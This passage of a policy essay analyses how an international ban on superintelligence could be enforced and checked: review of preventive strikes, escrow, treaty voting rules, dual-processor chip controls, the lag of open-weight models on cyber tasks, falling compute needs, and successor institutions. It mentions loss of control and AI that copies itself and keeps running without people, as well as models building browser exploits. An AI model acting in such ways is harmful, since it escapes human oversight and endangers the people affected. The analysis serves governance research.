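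This reply depends on somebody being able to control the superintelligence, though, and Scher and colleagues doubt that developers will learn how in time. If they don't, a race would end in loss of control, which is a good but separate reason for a ban. The reply also compares the ban only with an unregulated race. Ordinary regulation with public oversight might concentrate power less than either, although Scher and colleagues don't think it would be enough to prevent a catastrophe.

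Their reply assumes an enforcer led by two rival governments, with safeguards such as multilateral controls, narrow legal powers and transparency. A single state would have no partner to share control with, and it would keep its best tools secret. If it obeyed its own ban, nobody would have superintelligence, so part of the reply would still hold, but one government would have unmatched surveillance of everyone else.

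If the enforcing state exempted itself from the ban, the reply would fail completely. The state would be developing general AI alone after forcing its competitors to stop, and the handful of people Scher and colleagues fear would be its own officials.

Even the joint regime is better protected against abuse abroad than at home. The United States and China would each have a strong reason to object if the other used inspections to steal secrets or threaten its allies, but little reason to object if the other used its lists of chips and researchers against its own dissidents. Each could also veto an inquiry into itself.

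## Ways to keep the enforcer in check

An enforcer strong enough to police every country may also be strong enough to break its promises to them. Patell and Guest illustrate the problem with a simple model in which a leading state promises not to use its lead to threaten its rivals' survival. If breaking the promise would later gain the state *V* but bring a penalty of *m*, it will keep the promise only if *m* is at least as large as *V*. Money it has already spent to look trustworthy makes no difference, because that money is gone whatever it does next.

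The promise also becomes less credible over time. *V* grows with the lead, and a penalty that seems large today may matter little to a state that AI has made far richer. Other countries may also lose the power to impose it.

Whoever holds a safeguard must therefore be someone the enforcer can't ignore. That is easier to arrange if the enforcer still needs its partners' chips, inspectors or bases than if it has a decisive lead.

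### Review before and after an attack

In *The Preventive Use of Force*, Buchanan and Keohane proposed that outsiders review every preventive attack before and after it happens. A state that wanted to attack would sign a contract with a diverse group of other states, present its evidence to the Security Council and agree to let an impartial body examine the results afterward. If that body found that the attacker had misjudged the danger or used too much force, the attacker would face penalties such as paying compensation. Banta (2020), in *Grasping neither war nor peace*, explains that if the attacker was right, the states that had opposed it could have to pay for reconstruction or help keep the peace.

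The strongest states might promise compensation and then refuse to pay. Buchanan and Keohane suggested that, before attacking, these states put assets in *escrow*, where a third party holds them. The agreements that ended the Iran hostage crisis in 1981 used escrow.

A permanent member of the Security Council could also veto findings against itself. To prevent that, the Council could decide beforehand that votes on the review and its penalties are procedural. Procedural votes need nine of the 15 members and allow no veto. Because a permanent member can veto the decision on whether a vote is procedural, it would have to give up that right before the attack, while it still wanted the Council's approval.

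Penalties would have to be very large to stop an attack based on weak evidence. Suppose the enforcer gains *B* by destroying a real covert site and pays *P* for destroying an innocent one. In the earlier example, two checks left 13 suspicious buildings, nine of which were real. Bombing one at random is worth (9/13) × *B* − (4/13) × *P* on average, which is negative only if *P* is more than 2.25 times *B*. An enforcer that thought it was preventing human extinction would attack no matter how much money was in escrow. A penalty could do more to discourage an attack meant to cripple a commercial competitor, because the gain would be much smaller.

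Penalties for wrongly opposing an attack on an AI project would be hard to enforce. Suppose Russia blocked an attack on a real superintelligence project. If the project then failed, nobody could prove that it had been dangerous, and if it succeeded, humanity might not survive to impose the penalty.

Some critics whom Banta cites think the reviewers would need almost as much power as a world government. Buchanan replied that states that use force also want credibility and allies, so they have a reason to accept review. Figures in *The Preventive Use of Force* partly support him. Other countries paid about 80% of the cost of the 1991 Gulf War, which the Security Council had authorized. The Council had not authorized the 2003 Iraq war, and the United States was paying over 80% of the cost itself early in that war. But the United States invaded anyway, and an enforcer with a decisive lead would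 need allies even less.

Banta objects that the proposal neglects the harm that follows a war. Banta imagines the 2003 invasion of Iraq under Buchanan and Keohane's rules and concludes that such rules are very unlikely to keep preventive wars proportionate. This matters less for a single strike on a data center than for the overthrow of a government, unless the strike starts a wider war. *Governing the Preventive Use of Force* (2005) makes the more basic objection that Buchanan and Keohane do not show why a state is liable to be attacked before it has done anything. A ban partly answers this, because a member that exceeds the training limit has already broken a promise.

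Under the 2004 proposal, a state could take its case for an attack to a coalition of democracies if the Security Council blocked it. Buchanan and Keohane later became skeptical of this idea in *Precommitment Regimes for Intervention*, partly because they expected Russia and China to find such a coalition especially repugnant. They preferred to let a vulnerable democracy choose in advance which states may intervene if its government is overthrown by force. The democracy could cancel this permission at any time. That protects the democracy well, but it makes the arrangement a poor model for a ban, because a government with a covert project would cancel its permission too.

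### What the draft agreement requires of an attacker

Whatever its legal basis, Article XII of Scher and colleagues' draft limits what an attacker may do. The attacker may aim only to stop superintelligence, not to take territory or resources or change the government. It must publish a statement naming its targets and the conditions under which it will stop. It must stop when the coalition certifies that the forbidden work has ended, when the owners have verifiably given up or destroyed their chips, or when it decides for itself that the danger has passed.

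Much of this depends on the attacker's good faith. The attacker may delay the statement until security permits, with no deadline. It should first try sanctions and an appeal to the Security Council, except in "time-sensitive situations", and almost any training run is time-sensitive. The ban on occupation covers only permanent occupation. Each member of the Executive Council can veto the technical body's decisions, so an attacker on the Council could probably block the certificate that would require it to stop.

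Article XI lets any party complain that another has misused its right to attack. The accused state has 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the Executive Council finds a violation, it can demand more monitoring, make the offender give up chips, call for sanctions or recommend an attack on the offender.

These would be serious penalties, but the United States and China, the two most likely attackers, could each block a finding against itself. The version of *Article XII* on the book's website at least requires the Council to report its review to a conference of the parties, so other governments could see a weak verdict and object. Scher and colleagues' version omits this requirement.

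The two powers could also rewrite the limits. An amendment takes effect once the Council agrees to it, and other parties can only recommend changes. A party that objected could leave on 12 months' notice, but it would have to give up or disable its large chip clusters during that time, and the remaining parties could still attack it if they found evidence of forbidden work. The threat of leaving would therefore put little pressure on the Council.

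The consensus rule requires both powers to approve an inspection of a suspected site, but either can attack the site without asking the other. So the United States might find it easier to bomb a building in a country allied with China than to get inspectors into it.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which Scher and colleagues used as a model, has the opposite rule. When a member requests an inspection, it goes ahead unless three-quarters of a 41-member council vote within 12 hours to stop it. The rule is untested because no government is known to have requested such an inspection, but it would keep either power from blocking inspections of itself or an ally.

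Requiring consensus does have a purpose. *The Preventive Use of Force* cites a scholar who compared the Security Council's veto to a fuse, which disables the Council when the great powers clash so that it can't make the conflict worse. A council that could order an attack on a Chinese data center would be more dangerous than one that couldn't. But a consensus requirement is more useful for attacks than for inspections, and the draft applies it to inspections.

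### Separating the search from the decision to attack

Errors are easier to catch when the people who find a suspected site do not also decide whether to attack it. In March 2003 Mohamed ElBaradei, head of the IAEA, told the Security Council that documents about Iraqi attempts to buy uranium in Niger were forgeries. His staff could expose the mistake because they did not work for the American government, but they had no power to stop the invasion.

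Scher and colleagues' draft relies heavily on the parties' own intelligence services to detect breaches. The technical body must pass everything it learns to the United States and China, and any party with credible evidence may attack. A single state could find a suspected site, decide that it breaks the agreement and bomb it, all on its own. A stricter agreement could require technical staff to confirm the evidence and a panel of states with no stake in the case to approve the attack. A powerful state could still ignore these requirements, but everyone would know it had done so.

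The technical staff would also need protection from the states they served. In 2002 the United States led a successful campaign to remove José Bustani, the head of the organization that inspects chemical weapons, who had been trying to bring Iraq into the Chemical Weapons Convention. An international tribunal later ruled his dismissal unlawful. Under the draft, the Executive Council's members pay the coalition's regular budget and appoint the head of the technical body for four years. Neither member could dismiss the director alone, but either could refuse a second term.

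Hardware can make shared control harder to ignore. In *Part III* of the series that proposed tamper-proof cases for AI chips, Aarne and Petrie (2025) suggest that two rival blocs each supply a security processor for the same device. The device would lock if the two processors disagreed, so neither bloc could exploit a secret flaw in its own part. Countries outside both blocs could trust the device as long as they thought the blocs would not collude.

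The blocs would also have to watch each other's factories. Aarne and Petrie suggest testing a random sample of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If somebody had tampered with 1,000 devices, the chance that the sample included at least one of them would be 1 − 0.999<sup>1000</sup>, or about 63%. With 100 tampered devices, it would be only about 10%. This low detection rate is a serious problem because stealing a powerful model from a protected data center might take only one compromised device.

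Scher and colleagues mention stronger measures that their draft leaves out. The United States and China could install switches that let each permanently shut down the other's large clusters, or build chips that stop working unless several governments keep renewing their licenses. Such hardware could keep an enforcer from secretly building the general AI it denied to others. It would not restrict the enforcer's satellites, hackers and bombers, or chips without the new controls. Either power could also use it to threaten the other's economy in an unrelated dispute.

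### Expiry dates, legislatures and courts

One check on the enforcer is to make its powers expire unless somebody renews them. Under Scher and colleagues' draft, the head of the technical body can change training limits immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The default matters as much as the date, so a treaty could let the enforcer's authority to attack lapse every year unless most members voted to renew it. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had a similar rule. If a participant complained of a serious violation, UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so a veto couldn't stop their return. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in 2025, and Russia and China couldn't block it, though they refused to recognize the result.

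Renewal can become routine, though. Congress renewed the NSA's Section 702 surveillance powers in 2012, 2018 and 2024. It had learned of the FBI's improper searches before the 2024 renewal, which added new limits on the FBI.

Legislatures can stop an attack before it starts. In August 2013 the British House of Commons voted 285 to 272 against military action over Syria's use of chemical weapons. President Barack Obama then asked Congress to approve American strikes, and before it had decided, Russia arranged for Syria to give up its declared chemical weapons. The delay gave time for a settlement, although Syria apparently kept some chemical weapons.

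Secret attacks are harder for a legislature to stop. Patell and Guest explain that an American president must normally tell the congressional intelligence committees about a covert action before it begins. In extraordinary circumstances, the president may tell only eight members of Congress, or give notice afterward "in a timely fashion". They suggest replacing that phrase with a fixed deadline. They also warn that a carelessly worded law could fail to cover new kinds of attack. A 2014 bill on war powers, for example, covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, but a strike on a data center could take one night.

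Courts have done little to restrain attacks abroad. In 1998 the United States destroyed a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan that it said was linked to nerve gas. The evidence later looked weak, and the owner sued for compensation. An American appeals court rejected the case in 2010 because it thought judges should not second-guess a president's choice of foreign military targets. The owner of a wrongly bombed data center could expect the same result. China's courts and legislature answer to the Communist Party, so under a joint regime neither could independently check the Chinese side.

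### Convincing rivals that the lead is no threat

Patell and Guest look for ways in which the United States could show that it would not use powerful AI to threaten other states' survival. Some could begin soon, such as public pledges and tighter reporting to Congress, while others depend on technology that doesn't exist yet. The main options and their weaknesses are:

| Measure | Who or what enforces it | How it could fail |
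|---|---|---|
| Public pledge of restraint | Voters and foreign governments | Voters may not mind a broken promise to a rival |
| Officials with a record of restraint | The president who appoints them | The next president may choose others |
| AI systems that refuse to help violate another state's sovereignty | Developers and auditors | Users may get around the refusals, and rivals can't check secret systems |
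| AI chips held abroad in escrow | The host country, which could seize or destroy them | Dominance may be worth more than the chips |
| Weapons that fire only if somebody else attacks first | The weapons' own controls | The operator may deceive the sensors or keep other weapons |
| Automatic shutdown of military data centers after a surprise attack | The shutdown mechanism | A rival may fake the signal |

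Escrow works better with chips than with money, because a state could leave its chips abroad indefinitely and still use them remotely. If it were due to get money back on a fixed date, it could wait until then to attack. Weapons controls are easier to trust when the rule is simple. Disabling a missile when it enters a rival's airspace requires only its location, whereas limiting it to self-defense requires determining who started the war.

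Patell and Guest think no single measure would be enough, but several together might make a preventive war look like the worse choice, at least to rivals who doubt that a decisive American lead is coming. Most of these measures concern attacks, though, so an enforcer that secretly blackmailed foreign officials would probably trigger only the reporting rules.

*After Victory* (Ikenberry, 2001) gives a reason why a dominant state might willingly accept limits on its power, based on the settlements after the great wars that ended in 1815, 1918 and 1945. The winner's advantage is usually temporary, so it can gain more by building institutions that will still suit it after the advantage fades than by taking everything it can at once. Weaker states fear that the winner will dominate or abandon them, so it offers to limit its own power if they accept the new order. Institutions that are hard to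 leave and give everyone a regular say make the offer believable. Ikenberry's best case is the United States after 1945, with NATO and the new economic institutions. Woodrow Wilson's attempt at such a settlement after the First World War failed partly because the Senate refused to let the United States join the League of Nations.

This reasoning suits an enforcer whose lead might last only a year, because it would have to trade its advantage for lasting rules quickly. But the United States made its closest bargains after 1945 with countries that feared the Soviet Union more, whereas an enforcer would have to reassure the rivals it was policing. The "concert of democracies" that Ikenberry and others proposed more recently has the same weakness. Buchanan and Keohane point out that its members would promise not to use force against one another, which would exempt the countries most likely to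 intervene and offer nothing to outsiders.

### A suspected site in a country outside the ban

Suppose Scher and colleagues' draft is in force, and American software flags a warehouse in a country that never joined. Sales records suggest it holds 1,000 H100-equivalents, which could finish a forbidden training run in 12 days. By day 2, analysts think there is about a 70% chance that the cluster is real, close to the nine in 13 from the earlier example. Nobody knows whether training has begun.

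The United States should now share the evidence with the technical body, which would pass it to China. But the draft only encourages cooperation on countries outside the agreement, so the United States could withhold the evidence and lose its best chance of learning that it was wrong.

On day 3 the Executive Council asks the country's government for an explanation. A party to the agreement would have five days to answer and, if the Council then ordered an inspection, 24 hours to let inspectors in. A country outside the agreement doesn't have these duties, but this example assumes the Council allows it the same time. The government says the building belongs to a bank, and on day 9 it refuses to admit inspectors. If training began on day 0, it will finish in three days. With 100 chips, it would have had 108 days left on day 9, and with 10,000 it would have finished before the Council asked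 for an explanation.

The United States could now appeal to the Security Council, where the debate could easily last longer than the training run, or declare the situation time-sensitive and attack. Waiting would usually be better. A model just over the limit would resemble dozens that already exist, so the main risk of delay is that somebody might copy the model and move it elsewhere.

The Council could also start earlier. The chips must have gone missing before anyone installed them, perhaps months before, and the Council could have demanded an explanation then and agreed on what evidence would justify force.

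Suppose the United States bombs the warehouse on day 10 and publishes its statement the next day. The bombed country has not promised to refrain from reprisals, so it may retaliate. It also can't complain under Article XI because it isn't a party. The Executive Council must still review the attack, but it needs evidence from the site, and the country may refuse access.

After Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in 2007, Syria cleared the site. IAEA inspectors found uranium particles there in 2008, but the agency did not conclude until 2011 that the building had very likely been a reactor. Chips leave no such particles, so if a government removed the wreckage of a bombed warehouse, reviewers might never learn whether it had held a computing cluster.

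If the review found that the target was a bank, the United States could block the verdict. Under Buchanan and Keohane's 2004 proposal, it would have to put compensation in escrow and accept an impartial reviewer before attacking. Nobody could arrange that in ten days, so members would have to agree to it when they joined the ban. The hearing before an attack would still have to finish before the training run did. The review afterward would have no such deadline, so the need for speed does not justify letting the attacker veto it.

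## Whether a ban could outlast the enforcer's lead

A ban might have to last for decades, but two developments could end it sooner. Other states could catch up with the enforcer, which might then be unable to find their projects or deter them. Or better algorithms could make superintelligence so cheap to build that even an enforcer far ahead of every other government couldn't monitor everyone able to try. A new enforcer could replace one that had fallen behind, but no successor could do much once a few ordinary computers were enough to build superintelligence.

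### How large the lead is today

Nobody publishes measurements of a state's lead in narrow AI tools, and intelligence services have good reasons to hide any lead they have. Public measurements compare general models, so they are a poor guide to who leads in satellite surveillance but a better guide to who leads in hacking, where general models are strongest.

Most of them track how far *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, trail the best closed ones. For each leading open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. Epoch AI made a similar comparison with its own index of general ability. CAISI, the American government's center for testing AI, compared the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro with the frontier. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight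 Models on Cyber?* and Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* cover only hacking.

| Models compared with the closed frontier | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Best open-weight model (Chinese), December 2026 | 93 days | Raschka |
| Best American open-weight model, December 2026 | 177 days | Raschka |
| Best open-weight models since January 2026, on average | 4 months | Epoch AI |
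| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| Leading open-weight models on hacking, mid-2026 | 4 to 7 months | AISI |
| Best open-weight model on hacking, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months | Barry |

All of these gaps are shorter than the year that Turchin thought a decisive lead might last, but they haven't shrunk steadily. On the day their weights came out, Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind, DeepSeek-R1 130 days, Kimi K3 95 days and Kimi K3.1 Pro 64 days. AISI found that the gap in hacking had narrowed from between 6 and 10 months in most of 2025, but Barry's later figure is no smaller than AISI's. Raschka notes that companies may have reached these scores earlier with private models, so a government with access to unreleased systems could have a longer lead than the table shows.

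A gap measured in months can also hide a large difference on the hardest tasks. In July 2026, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* tested whether models could exploit 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The best American models gained full control of the program using an average of 20 of the flaws, while Kimi K3 did so with none.

That advantage may not last long either. In November, Epoch AI's researchers gave GLM 5.3, a Chinese open-weight model that anyone can download, security fixes for Firefox that had not yet reached users. The model used the fixes to find the flaws and built working attacks on six recent versions of the browser for about $1,000 each, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*. Claude Mythos Preview's attacks on Firefox had seemed exceptional seven months earlier, though the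 two models were tested differently.

The American lead in chips is larger. Bogaart and colleagues report that 72% of the world's AI computing capacity since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's main maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mostly because it can't get enough high-bandwidth memory.

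Smuggling reduces this lead. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of China's computing power. Nearly 300,000 of those 660,000 come from indictments and press investigations, and the rest is an allowance for undetected smuggling. Trade records also suggest smuggling. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded importing $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion. In December 2026 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told a Senate committee he believed that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

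### What happens to the lead when the leader stops too

Scher and colleagues' draft would freeze the enforcer's general AI along with everyone else's. Among countries that complied, this would preserve the American lead in general models, because China couldn't lawfully train anything to match them.

Covert projects would be under no such limit. Going by the gaps above, a project that began with the best open-weight model and advanced at the industry's normal speed would catch up with the enforcer's best model in three to eight months. A project with few chips would be slower. At a fifth of the normal speed, it would need 15 to 40 months. After catching up, the violator would have better hacking tools and defenses than the enforcer.

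The ban would allow everyone to improve narrow AI, so rivals could lawfully catch up with the enforcer in the tools that Turchin's plan depends on. It would protect only the enforcer's lead in general AI, which the enforcer had promised to stop developing. Rivals with better narrow tools could learn what the enforcer's satellites look for and hide it, or could stop fearing the enforcer.

An enforcer that lost its lead would lose its abilities gradually. Its software for reading satellite images would work as well as before even if a rival had a better language model, and large data centers would still be hard to hide. The enforcer would sooner lose its ability to break into well-defended networks, which is its main way to stop a strong state without a war.

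### How quickly the forbidden work gets cheaper

Even if no rival gained on the enforcer, enforcement would get harder each year. *The Closing Window* cites estimates that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 a year.

At the lowest rate, a factor of 3 a year, the compute required falls by a factor of 3<sup>5</sup>, or 243, in five years. A training run that takes 10,000 chips today would then take about 41 chips running for the same length of time. To prohibit training systems with the same ability, the limit would have to fall from 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP to about 4 × 10<sup>21</sup>.

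The limit on unmonitored clusters would have to fall as well. A cluster of 16 H100s needs about two years to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP but would reach the new limit in three days. To keep the two-year margin, inspectors would have to monitor anything more powerful than about a fifteenth of an H100, which includes the best graphics cards in gaming computers.

In general, if a run needs *N* chips today and the requirement falls by a factor of *r* each year, it will fit on 16 chips after ln(*N*/16) / ln(*r*) years. For a run that needs 10,000 chips today:

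| Yearly fall in computing needed | Chips needed after five years | Limit that forbids the same ability after five years | Years until 16 chips are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 times | About 4,000 | 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 35 |
| 1.5 times | About 1,300 | 1.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP | 16 |
| 3 times | 41 | 4 × 10<sup>21</sup> FLOP | 6 |
| 60 times | Less than one | 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP | 1.6 |

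The rate in the last row can't realistically hold for five years, since it would cut the compute needed to 1.3 × 10<sup>15</sup> FLOP, about one second's work for a single H100. But one year at that rate would reduce the compute needed by as much as nearly four years at the lowest estimate. The rates of 1.2 and 1.5 illustrate how far a ban would have to slow progress. The yearly factor would have to be about 1.24 or less for 16 chips to remain too few for 30 years.

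Chips already hidden would also become more dangerous if training needed fewer of them. Smugglers may have brought 660,000 into China, enough for 66 clusters of 10,000 chips. If a run needed only 41 chips, the same stock could supply about 16,000 clusters, or fewer if some chips had broken down by then.

### What governments could undo

*The Closing Window* lists 15 ways in which governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, and rates how hard each would be to reverse. It considers five almost impossible to reverse:

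- continued improvement in algorithms
- new kinds of AI that need much less computing, or that gain dangerous abilities just by running for longer
- training a catastrophically dangerous model
- releasing such a model
- releasing AI that can copy itself and keep running without people

It rates six more as difficult to reverse, including the spread of untracked chips and society's growing dependence on AI. It rates only four as reversible, one of which is a lack of deterrence and enforcement.

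That last rating suggests that somebody else could take up enforcement after the ban's enforcer had lost its lead. According to the paper, though, weak enforcement can also cause restrictions on research to fail. Algorithms then improve, and somebody can train a dangerous model with less computing. Governments could start patrolling again after a two-year gap, but they couldn't make researchers forget what they had learned in the meantime.

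These ratings are the judgment of one researcher, Peter Barnett, who wrote the paper and co-wrote the draft agreement with Scher. The rating for algorithms is still hard to dispute, because published training methods remain available long after chips wear out.

### Why the ban has to cover research, and how hard that is to check

Restrictions on research are meant to slow the fall in computing needs. *The Closing Window* argues that some would probably be necessary to restrain AI for more than a few months. By the formula above, slowing progress from a factor of 3 a year to 1.5 would give inspectors about ten more years before a run that needs 10,000 chips today could be done on 16.

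A ban would probably slow progress, because the historical rate came from an industry that published much of its work and tested ideas on large clusters, and a ban would end most of that publishing and testing. How much progress would slow is a guess. AI that automates AI research could counteract the slowdown, and independent forecasters cited by Scher and colleagues give median dates between 2028 and 2033 for its arrival.

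A ban on research would be harder to check than a ban on training. Inspectors could keep a register of researchers and interview them regularly about their work, as *The Closing Window* suggests, but researchers could move to a country that refused to cooperate. Governments would also have to show that they had no secret research programs, which even an honest government couldn't easily prove. A state that keeps inspectors out of its military data centers will probably keep them out of its classified laboratories too.

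Having few top researchers to watch would help inspectors, but a small team might need only a few chips to test an idea and would leave only notes and code as evidence. Some permitted work would also be hard to separate from forbidden work, since a faster way to train a medical model might train a general one faster too.

Enforcement of the research rules also has to work nearly every time, because inspectors can punish a leaker but can't make the discovery secret again. Suppose there is a 10% chance each year that somebody leaks a discovery that cuts computing needs tenfold. Over 20 years that makes two leaks on average, enough to reduce a 10,000-chip training run to 100 chips.

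### Keohane on what survives a hegemon

If the enforcer loses its lead while general AI is still difficult to build, others must uphold the ban for it to last. *After Hegemony*, Keohane's 1984 book on cooperation after a hegemon's decline, explains how they could do so.

Keohane began by explaining why governments that share an interest still fail to cooperate. Each is unsure whether the others will keep their promises, and every new bargain takes time and effort. He borrowed from the economist Ronald Coase, who showed that people can bargain their way to an efficient result if the law is clear about who is liable, information is good, and bargaining takes little time and effort. World politics mostly lacks these conditions, and Keohane thought institutions could partly supply them. Institutions gather information about who is complying, set standards for judging behavior, and bring the same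 governments together on many issues, so that a government that cheats on one will face consequences on others.

Creating an institution is hard, so governments may keep one they would not now be willing to build. A hegemon can therefore matter a great deal at the start and much less later. In the earlier example of two powers sharing the burden of a ban, each came out 5 units ahead. If each would lose 6 units negotiating the ban, they would not create it. But if another state had already set it up, they would gain by keeping it going.

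Keohane's evidence was mixed. The United States and other rich oil importers founded the International Energy Agency after the 1973 oil crisis. He found that it did little good in the shortage of 1979, but that when the Iran–Iraq War cut supplies in 1980, it helped persuade members to use their stocks instead of bidding up the price.

Realists reply that states care about power as well as shared benefits. The political scientist Joseph Grieco argued in 1988 that a government may refuse a bargain that would benefit both sides if its partner would gain more, because the partner could later use that advantage against it. In 1994 John Mearsheimer went further, arguing that institutions mostly reflect the balance of power and have little effect of their own. On his view, a ban built on American superiority would change or collapse once that superiority was gone.

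More recent events support both sides. The United States withdrew from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, in 2017, and the 11 remaining countries signed a revised version the following year. But the United States stayed in the World Trade Organization and blocked new judges for its appeals court, which stopped working in December 2019. An institution may cope better when a founder leaves than when a founder stays and obstructs it.

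Keohane limited his argument to countries with substantial interests in common, and he wrote mainly about rich market economies, most of them American allies. The United States and China are not in that position, and military rivals have more reason than trading partners to worry about who gains more. If both governments mainly feared losing control of superintelligence, the ban would protect them equally and his argument would apply fairly well. If each mainly feared the other's superintelligence, the realists would probably be right, and the ban would be at risk whenever the balance of power shifted.

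### A group of powers

The easiest successor to imagine is the joint American and Chinese council in Scher and colleagues' draft, perhaps with more members. It would already have voting rules, inspectors and a record of each side's compliance, so its members wouldn't need to negotiate everything again. The earlier calculation of shared costs also favored a group of two, since neither member can leave without ending the ban.

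Concern about relative gains, by contrast, is strongest when there are only two powers, because any gain by one is a relative loss for the other. Snidal argued in 1991 that this concern weakens quickly as the number of states grows, because a state that loses a little to one partner may gain on another. So states in a larger group would worry less about relative gains but have more trouble with free riders.

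Falling computing needs would force the group to expand. Two powers can dominate a technology that takes 10,000 chips, but dozens of governments could build one that takes 41, and enforcement would then depend on all of them at least policing their own territory. *The Closing Window* warns that a war between the United States and China would stop even basic diplomacy, and could convince each side that more advanced AI would win the war.

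The group could also survive in name while its rules weakened. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls through a committee called CoCom, in which any member could veto another's sale to the Soviet bloc. The members closed it in 1994. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has far more members, including Russia, but none can veto another's exports. A similar successor to a ban would leave each country to judge its own chip sales and research.

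### An international agency

An agency would depend less on anyone's lead in AI, because its inspectors would have the right to enter buildings instead of relying on satellites and spies. Keohane thought supplying information was what institutions did best. The limits on nuclear weapons long outlived the American monopoly, and an international agency did most of the inspecting.

But that agency could only report breaches, not stop them. An AI agency would also need powerful states to act on what it found. If none were willing, its reports would just show publicly who was cheating, which might encourage others to cheat. This is the strongest form of the realist objection, and an agency can answer it only in part. It could control things that governments want, such as licenses to run large clusters or access to new chips, and withhold them without a vote of the great powers, but this would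 matter little to a country that could make its own chips.

An agency would also need experts who kept up with the research it was policing, or they would approve dangerous work without realizing it. But if they kept up by doing such work themselves, the methods could leak from the agency too.

### No successor

If nobody takes over enforcement, the ban lapses and the race resumes, probably faster than before. Bogaart and colleagues report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Scher and colleagues' draft tracks new chips but still allows their production for permitted uses. If production kept growing at that rate for five years, annual output would be almost 100 times today's. If secret research had also cut computing needs 243-fold, companies could jump straight to systems far beyond the old frontier, with no gradual steps from which to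 learn about their dangers. A ban that also capped chip production would reduce this risk but cost much more.

Other governments would foresee the end of the enforcer's lead. One that expected it to run out in two years would have little reason to risk a covert project now. It could stockpile chips, train engineers on permitted work and wait. *The Closing Window* predicts that some states will stockpile chips before a ban begins. The enforcer might panic and either attack its most threatening rival while it still could or abandon the ban first to get a head start.

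A temporary ban could still be worthwhile if alignment researchers used the time well. Five years might be enough to solve some of the problems that justify the ban, or to persuade governments to agree on something better. But nobody can promise that progress, and if the ban ended without it, the race that followed would be more dangerous.

### What to build before the lead ends

Turchin's plan would give the enforcer about a year to build a successor, which is probably too short. The IAEA opened in 1957 and took until 1997 to adopt the model agreement that lets its inspectors look well beyond the sites governments declare. Many countries accepted that agreement later, and some still haven't.

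Tracking chips is the most urgent task. At the growth rate above, next year's new chips will have about one and a half times the computing power of all the AI chips made before them. Starting a year late would therefore leave more computing power untracked than is now in use. If tracking started soon, today's untracked chips would make up about 1% of total computing power within five years, though even that could be enough for many forbidden runs if algorithms kept improving. *The Closing Window* recommends building devices into new chips that let them work only if they report their location. It also suggests selling fewer chips to small buyers, who could rent computing power from large data centers instead.

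Limiting chip production to a few companies would help a ban last, because a successor to the enforcer could then control the supply without matching its predecessor's intelligence services. Monitoring devices would also have to withstand attacks by governments, and the current ones are only prototypes and demonstrations.

The agency needs protection from its founders. A treaty could keep officials in office until their successors are appointed, so that no member could shut the agency down by blocking appointments, as the United States did to the trade court. It could fund the agency independently of the enforcer, for instance through a fee on each new chip. It could also set out in advance how new powers join the council, since a rising state without a seat has reason to want the council to fail. The enforcer would have to agree to these rules while it was still ahead. Ikenberry's account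 of earlier settlements gives it a motive, because the rules would still protect it after it lost its lead.

Rival governments could start with smaller steps. *The Closing Window* suggests that the United States and China tell each other where their major data centers are and how capable their unreleased models have become. It cites as precedent the START treaties, under which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of nuclear sites despite deep distrust.

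Nobody knows when it would be too late to act, because nobody can say how many untracked chips are too many or predict a model's capabilities before it is trained. The paper concludes that governments should act early. That is good advice for cheap measures like a chip register, which would be useful even without a ban. It is less convincing for limits on research, which would have real drawbacks from the first day and might prove unnecessary.
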